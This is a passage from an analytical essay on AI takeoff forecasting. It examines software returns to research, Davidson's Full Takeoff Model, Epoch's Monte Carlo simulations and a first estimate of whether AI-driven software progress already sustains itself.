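A simple case with two sectors shows why links matter. Suppose AI does all the software and hardware research, with no penalty for parallel work. Better algorithms and better chips both increase the supply of AI labour in each sector, and the condition becomes:

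**r for software + r for hardware > 1**

If r is 0.8 for software and 0.3 for hardware, neither sector could accelerate by itself, but together they could, because the sum of 1.1 exceeds 1. Davidson's 2023 estimate for hardware was 5.2, far above what is needed. Physical capital accounts for 30% of hardware research in his model, which would reduce hardware's contribution to 3.6. Manufacturers also have to build the improved chips, so the hardware loop is slower than the software loop even if it is stronger. Epoch AI likewise says that a software singularity requires considerably stronger conditions than acceleration driven by software and hardware together.

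AI progress can also speed itself up through revenue. If more capable AI raises a company's revenue, the company can buy more chips and data to make its next model more capable. This can happen inside one firm before AI visibly affects the whole economy. In principle, this loop could sustain an acceleration without any improvement in algorithms, if it were strong enough on its own.

### A test with current data

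Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors used *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to make a first estimate of whether the software loop already sustains itself. They multiplied three quantities and compared the result with 1:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grow about threefold a year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1.
2. **The gain in research from more capable AI.** This is the least certain quantity, so they first worked out what it would have to be.
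3. **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** Multiplying effective compute by e, about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks.

The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than that.

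To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and his co-authors used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive. They compared this with early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit. The score of the best Claude model in their comparison had risen 16 points since then. A fourfold increase spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the required 15%, so they conclude that the loop doesn't currently sustain itself. They also think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

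The conclusion depends on several assumptions that are easy to vary:

| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, inputs still threefold | 7% | 9% |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |

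Epoch AI's best guess for progress across all of training is tenfold, which would put the estimated gain above the threshold unless research inputs have also grown faster than assumed. They may well have, as OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The twofold gain is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The last row matters because the effect of capability on research is probably increasing, and an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise above the threshold.

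The survey also asked about the engineers' own productivity, which isn't the same as total research output. If experiments limit progress, a fourfold gain in engineering speeds up research by less than fourfold. In addition, the fourfold figure comes from users of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure progress up to Opus 4.8.

Feedback below the threshold can still be important. With the published numbers, the product is about 0.56. In a steady state, feedback of that strength multiplies the growth that other inputs would cause by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. AI could therefore more than double the pace of software progress over time without causing sustained acceleration.

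In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill described the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They reviewed reasons why an acceleration might end and didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

The best-measured field is computer chess, where the estimate of r for the engine Stockfish is 0.83. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against a software singularity. The estimate is only about one standard error below 1, and the central estimates for other kinds of software are above 1. However, few of these estimates fully subtract the contribution of experiments. Correcting them would lower the values, so the estimates above 1 support a singularity less than they seem to.

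Sceptics can also argue that software has depended on better hardware, since the two have improved at similar rates. If so, the historical r describes a process that would weaken once the supply of chips stopped growing. This is a strong argument against a long acceleration on fixed hardware, but it applies much less to the years before AGI, when Davidson expects the stock of chips to grow quickly.

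Another objection is that AI might speed up only the easier parts of research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low-hanging fruit, its early contribution is a poor guide to how much it can eventually pick. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this kind of temporary speed-up a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half the computation needed to train an AI model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computation to zero, total efficiency would only double. Progress would then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

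Some gains also have a low limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. But other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude, and more capable AI may be able to work on parts that earlier systems couldn't. Records of which algorithms AI is improving, and by how much, would help distinguish a short spurt from a lasting acceleration.

Limits on data could also stop the loop. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Developers may be able to gain from better filtering of training text only once. But AI systems may be able to design new training environments, so this part of the data supply could grow along with AI labour.

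Even if software progress did speed itself up, the acceleration might be limited to certain kinds of task. AI could become very good at mathematics, optimising algorithms and other work that a computer can check quickly, while improving more slowly at tasks with no clear test. Software efficiency would then pass the threshold without a similar acceleration in the wider set of cognitive tasks that Davidson's forecast covers. His model can't represent this, because it links both research and the rest of the economy to the size of the same training run.

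Forecasters take the possibility seriously but don't expect it soon. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about full automation, and whether progress then accelerated would still depend on the returns to research.

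## Finding which forecasts depend most on the software assumptions

The software settings affect some of the Full Takeoff Model's results much more than others. A hand calculation gives a first idea of the differences if it leaves out AI's own contribution to research.

### A calculation by hand

The best-guess effective FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude. Davidson assumes that developers can cover one of the four by giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. The other three have to come from better software, better chips and more chip production, which together supply about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing 3 by 0.4 gives a takeoff of 7.5 years, which he rounds to eight.

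Software supplies about 0.14 of the 0.4, and this part is proportional to r. With human research growing at 25% a year and everything else unchanged, the calculation gives:

| r | Software growth rate | Orders of magnitude a year, all sources | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.35 | 8.5 years |
| 1.25 | 31% | 0.40 | 7.5 years |
| 2.5 | 63% | 0.54 | 5.6 years |
| 5 | 125% | 0.81 | 3.7 years |

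The highest r is more than six times the lowest, but it makes takeoff only 2.3 times as fast, because hardware and spending add 0.26 orders of magnitude a year regardless of software progress. If software stopped improving, takeoff would last about 11 years.

The same method works for some of the other settings:

| Setting | Range | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|
| Software returns (r) | 0.8 to 5 | 8.5 to 3.7 years |
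| Growth of human software research | 15% to 40% a year | 8.7 to 6.2 years |
| Distance to the software ceiling at the start of takeoff | 5 orders of magnitude to no limit | 7.8 to 7.5 years |
| Effective FLOP gap | 1 to 8 orders of magnitude | 1.4 to 17.5 years |

The gap matters far more than anything about software. The ceiling hardly matters over such a short period.

A narrow gap is especially quick to cross. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the largest training run uses a growing share of the world's chips, and by about 0.4 after that. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, takeoff can end during the faster period.

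### What feedback adds

In the full simulation, AI automation cuts the best-guess takeoff from about 12 years to five. The 12-year figure is higher than the hand calculation's 7.5 years because the simulation includes more delays and bottlenecks.

The *Takeoff speeds report* repeats this comparison for scenarios with short, medium and long timelines to AGI, and for conservative and aggressive versions of the medium one. It measures takeoff both in the whole economy and in research tasks alone:

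| Scenario | Economy, with AI automation | Economy, without | Research tasks, with AI automation | Research tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years | 4.4 years | 8.8 years |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years | 5.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years | 18.0 years | 56.8 years |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years | 0.9 years |
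| Medium, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years | 32.3 years | 49.4 years |

Davidson concludes that automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. In the table, the factor ranges from 1.5 to 4.5, and it is 2.8 for the medium best guess in the economy. In his summary, takeoff takes 12 years without automation, which is closer to the 12.5 years for research tasks than to the 14.0 years for the economy.

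Without automation, takeoff in the economy takes longer in the short scenario than in the medium one, which looks odd. This is probably because there can be too few chips to run AI when AGI needs little training. Research employs far fewer people than the whole economy, which would explain why the corresponding takeoff in research takes only 8.8 years.

These comparisons switch off AI's help with hardware research and the wider economy as well as with software, so they don't isolate the software feedback loop. But they suggest why r may matter more than the hand calculation implies. In the earlier example, AI does a fifth of research tasks and takes over another tenth each year, and total research input grows at 62% a year. If that pace continued, software would eventually grow at 50% a year with an r of 0.8 and 155% with an r of 2.5. With human research alone, the rates are 20% and 63%.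 Feedback therefore widens the difference in software growth, but it also shortens takeoff, so r need not change the length of takeoff by more years.

### Changing one setting at a time

To find out which settings matter most, Davidson and Epoch moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. Davidson's summary ranks the settings by their effect on takeoff time:

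1. The training requirement for AGI
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The parallelisation penalty, λ
4. Software returns, r
5. How much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. How strongly the tasks that people still do hold back research, ρ
7. How far extra computation at the time of use can replace training

The training requirement comes first partly because it limits the gap. If AGI needs 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP and developers have already done a training run of 3 × 10²⁴, the gap can't exceed 11.5 orders of magnitude. (Davidson's summary says 7.5, which is apparently a mistake.) Davidson lowers the limit to nine because he doubts that a run of 10²⁷ would reach the 20% mark. If AGI needed only 10³¹, the gap could be at most four orders of magnitude.

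If the requirement is low, takeoff also starts while the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips. Davidson estimates that this share had room to grow by three to four orders of magnitude when he wrote, but will have room for only one to two by 2030. An early takeoff can therefore cover more of the gap by concentrating existing chips in one run, without waiting for better algorithms or new factories.

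Only one of the seven settings, r, concerns software alone. The parallelisation penalty, the ease of automating research and the strength of bottlenecks also affect hardware research, so their ranks overstate their importance for software. The ceiling is not in the list, which fits the hand calculation.

A setting's rank depends on both how strongly the model responds to it and the range Davidson considers plausible. The range for r extends much further above the best guess than below it. If its upper end were 2.5 instead of 5, the spread in the hand calculation would shrink from 4.8 years to 2.9, and r might rank lower. The penalty may rank too high because the test changes it without adjusting r. Kannegieter's test has the same problem.

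A higher r shortens takeoff and brings AGI forward. The gap, as explained earlier, moves the two results in opposite directions:

| Change | Takeoff | Arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher software returns | Shorter | Earlier |
| Lower training requirement for AGI | Shorter | Earlier |
| Narrower gap, with the same requirement for AGI | Shorter | Later |

Davidson's labels "aggressive" and "conservative" refer to takeoff speed, so an aggressive (narrow) gap can delay AGI. The earliest plausible date for AGI comes from combining a high r with a wide gap.

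### What the ranking misses

Epoch AI calls the test "a superficial sensitivity analysis" on its page about the website. One weakness is that the test can miss how much a setting's effect varies with circumstances. In the hand calculation, raising r from 0.8 to 2.5 shortens takeoff by eight months if the gap is two orders of magnitude, by three years if it is four, and by almost seven years if it is eight. A test that holds the gap at four orders of magnitude gives only the three-year figure.

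The fifth and sixth settings interact in a similar way. If AI can do 20% of research tasks when takeoff begins, plentiful AI labour can raise research input at most 3.1-fold with a ρ of −0.25 and 1.6-fold with a ρ of −1. If research is easier to automate and AI can do 40% of tasks at that point, the limits are 12.9-fold and 2.8-fold. The strength of the bottlenecks then changes the limit by a factor of about 4.6, compared with about 1.9 in the first case.

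A reviewer of a draft raised this problem in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer suggested averaging each setting's effect over many values of the others, measuring how pairs of settings interact, and calculating how strongly each setting correlates with the results when all of them vary at once. The correlations would not necessarily show a setting's own effect, because settings that tend to move together can both correlate with a fast takeoff even if only one of them causes it.

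Varying the settings also can't reveal errors in the equations. The same reviewer argued that the model shouldn't treat software efficiency as the same multiplier at every scale. In published measurements comparing LSTMs with transformers, each tenfold increase in training computation raised the transformer's advantage by about 50%. If the gains from better software grew at that rate over the 12 orders of magnitude in training computation between the training runs of the time and AGI, the model would underestimate software progress about 150-fold.

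That extrapolation goes far beyond the measurements, but it shows the possible size of an error that changing r can't reveal. Across the best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude, the same effect would be about fivefold, or nearly two years of progress at the pace used in the hand calculation. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply an even stronger dependence on scale.

### Ten thousand simulations

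Epoch also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, changing all the settings at once by drawing their values at random. For nearly every setting, half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

For r, half the draws are between 0.8 and 1.25 and half are between 1.25 and 5. Before any adjustments, a quarter of the draws are below 1 and a quarter are above 2.5. The simulations therefore give considerable weight to Davidson's original estimate of r, even though the best-guess run halves it.

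The draws are not independent. Davidson describes three correlations as the most important:

- If investment grows quickly in one area of AI, it probably grows quickly in the others. This correlation is strong.
- A higher training requirement for AGI tends to come with a wider gap, because expensive forms of training might be necessary for some tasks but not others.
- A lower training requirement tends to come with faster growth in investment, since spending starts from a smaller base.

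None of these involves r. Davidson thinks he probably made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results. But no draw can fall outside the range he chose, which has the opposite effect.

The training requirement for AGI comes from the distribution in Bio Anchors, but Davidson raises it by one order of magnitude and cuts from 10% to 4% the probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution used. When the program discards a combination because it implies too much automation already, it redraws everything except the training requirement, because Bio Anchors had already accounted for AGI not seeming close.

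Redrawing removes many wide gaps that start too close to existing AI, and lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. This alone shortens the median takeoff from about five years to four. The possibility that research is much easier to automate than other work shortens it further, to about three years.

| Percentile | Takeoff in the economy | Takeoff in research tasks | Year of full automation |
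|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 years | 0.9 years | 2025 |
| 10% | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 2029 |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 2.2 years | 2032 |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 2043 |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 9.6 years | 2070 |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 2100 or later |

The takeoff figures cover only simulations that reach full automation before 2100. Between a tenth and a fifth of the simulations don't, and their takeoffs would probably be slow. Including them would therefore lengthen the slow end of the distribution and somewhat raise the median.

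### Takeoff in the economy and in research

Takeoff takes longer when measured in research tasks than in the economy because it usually starts earlier. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy, it may already be able to automate most of AI research. Making research easier to automate speeds up progress by either measure, but it also moves the start of takeoff in research to an earlier date, when AI still provides little help. The speedup is therefore clearest in the figures for the economy.

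Changing r doesn't move the starting point in this way, because r doesn't affect how much effective compute a task requires. With a higher r, the largest training run crosses the whole gap sooner, whichever measure a forecaster uses.

Takeoffs of less than a year happen mainly because the gap is narrow and the largest training run can still be given many more chips. In some of these simulations, AI has also automated much of AI research before takeoff begins. Evidence that software returns (r) are low would therefore not rule out a very fast takeoff.

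Epoch also ran a version with a much lower median training requirement for AGI, about 10³¹ instead of 10³⁶. The median takeoff in the economy fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile fell from 12.5 to 6.1. Takeoff in research tasks changed much less, from 4.3 years to 3.7 at the median, and didn't get shorter in the fastest fifth of the distribution. The training requirement therefore has a fairly small effect on how long AI takes to go from automating a fifth of research tasks to automating all of them, even though it ranks first for takeoff in the economy.

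Davidson's own forecast has a similar median to the simulations but a wider spread, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th of 20 years. He expects delays that the model leaves out, but also gives more weight to sudden jumps in capability. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post that summarises his conclusions, gives about a 10% chance that takeoff in research tasks takes less than one year, 30% that it takes less than three and 70% that it takes less than ten.

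### The year of full automation

Raising r from 1.25 to 2.5 brings AGI forward by about three years, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson's summary gives a range of two to five years for a more aggressive assumption about software progress. Other changes have effects of similar size or larger:

| Change | How much earlier AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Lower the median training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ | About 10 years |
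| Let AI speed up research and the economy before AGI | About 6 years |
| Let extra computation at the time of use replace some training | About 5 years |
| Raise r from 1.25 to 2.5 | About 3 years |
| Let spending on training grow faster than in Bio Anchors | About 2 years |

The first figure compares medians from two sets of simulations, while most of the others describe changes to a single run, so small differences between rows aren't very informative. Even so, the ranking for takeoff time doesn't apply to dates. Replacing training with computation at the time of use ranks seventh for takeoff, three places below r, but it shifts the arrival of AGI more than a doubling of r does.

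The human–AI split affects the date as well as the speed of takeoff, because AI starts helping researchers long before it can do all their work. This help is the main reason the model forecasts AGI earlier than Bio Anchors, whose median is 2053. If AGI requires 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude, the forecast moves from 2050 to 2044. If AGI requires 10³⁹ and the gap is six, it moves from 2062 to 2050.

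The software limit has little influence on these dates unless it is very close. The *Takeoff speeds report* says that hardware limits don't significantly affect the results if they are at or above 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar. The model treats the software limit in the same way, but the report gives no equivalent threshold for it, so the hardware finding only suggests that a distant software limit would also have little effect.

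### The pace of software on the way to AGI

The simulations also track how quickly software, hardware and the world economy double in the years before full automation. Each figure is a median calculated separately, so the figures in one column don't describe a single simulation:

| Median doubling time | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 2.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.2 years |
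| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 years | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |
| World output | 21.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.4 years | 0.7 years |

The first software figure depends almost entirely on r and the growth of human research. A doubling time of 2.9 years is a growth rate of 24%, very close to the 25% that Davidson's r implies for human research before wake-up. Doubling r would cut the doubling time to about 1.4 years, while an r of 0.8 would raise it to 4.3 years.

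This match is also relevant to whether the simulations adjust r for the parallelisation penalty. With a λ of 0.7 and no adjustment, the growth rate would be about 17.5% and the doubling time four years. The median doubling time is shorter, which suggests that the settings do reproduce past progress, but this is weak evidence because the random draws for r lean towards high values and AI already contributes a little to research at that stage.

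Five years before full automation, software progress is still close to the pace that people alone would achieve after wake-up. The sharp acceleration in the last two years depends on how much research AI has taken over, how strongly the remaining human tasks slow research, r, and the parallelisation penalty.

These late figures are also sensitive to timing. If software's doubling time falls from 1.2 years to ten weeks within a single year, an error of a few months in the date of full automation greatly changes the forecast for a given month. Forecasters can check the model against data much more reliably in the earlier period. The world output figures are probably too high in any case, because the model ignores delays in deploying AI.

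### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, which he defines as AI that very significantly surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. His main argument is that software doubles yearly and that research effort will increase more than tenfold once AGI arrives.

He doesn't say how much software has to improve to reach this point. Suppose it takes ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, and research input increases exactly tenfold when AGI arrives. If progress then continued at a constant pace, the time would depend heavily on the assumptions about software:

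| Software doubling time before the increase | Parallelisation penalty, λ | New doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1.2 months | 1 year |
| 2.2 years | 1 | 2.7 months | 2.2 years |
| 2.2 years | 0.7 | 5.3 months | 4.4 years |

With Davidson's own forecast of 2.2 years, a tenfold increase in effort isn't enough to support his conclusion. The conclusion requires a much larger increase or further acceleration after AGI. Both are plausible in his model, which allows for enormous numbers of AI researchers and, a year before full automation, has software doubling about every ten weeks. Hardware could also be improving quickly by then.

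The values of r and the ceiling matter most for the length of this period, because the split between people and AI no longer limits progress. If r is 1.25 when AGI arrives and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, r falls below 1 after a hundredfold improvement. If the ceiling is only five orders of magnitude away, r falls below 1 after a tenfold improvement. In both cases, software progress on fixed hardware would start to slow before the thousandfold gain was complete, unless the penalty made it slow from the start.

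Davidson mentions other possible delays. Software may have become much harder to improve by then, and researchers may have to wait for experiments or repeat training runs that last months. If training AGI takes less than about 10²⁸ FLOP, there may also be too few chips to run many AI researchers. He still expects superintelligence within a year, but the model's treatment of experiments is too uncertain to confirm that.

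### Why published results differ

Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045. Davidson's summary gives 2.9 years and 2043. Both takeoff figures exclude simulations in which AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, so that exclusion can't explain the difference between them.

Random variation can't explain the difference of more than eight months either. Judging by the spread of the results, repeating a set of 10,000 simulations with the same settings should change the median takeoff by only a few weeks, so the settings or the code must have differed. Neither source explains the change, although Epoch AI wrote when it launched the website that it was still developing the model.

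Smaller discrepancies also suggest that the published material mixes several versions. The text of Davidson's summary gives about 11 years for the 90th percentile of takeoff time, but its table gives 12.5. Epoch AI's page about the website expresses the training requirement in "2022 FLOP", while the report uses 2020 algorithms as its baseline. If software improved at 25% a year, using the same number with the later baseline would raise the requirement by a factor of about 1.6. At the hand calculation's pace, this would delay AGI by about half a year, which is too little to explain the whole difference in dates.

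The best-guess date for full automation also varies, from 2044 in Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors to 2040 in the playground, where Kannegieter's test of the penalty started. The option to replace some training with computation at the time of use may explain most of this difference. Including it brings the best-guess date forward by about five years, according to Davidson's report, and the reviewer noted that it was switched off in the draft.

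Switching between published versions of the model can move the predicted arrival of AGI by two to four years, about as much as changing some software assumptions does. Doubling r, for example, moves it by about three years. To measure the effect of a change in r, a user therefore has to run the model twice with the same code, changing only r. If the user instead compares a new run with a figure from the report, they could mistake a difference between versions for an effect of software.
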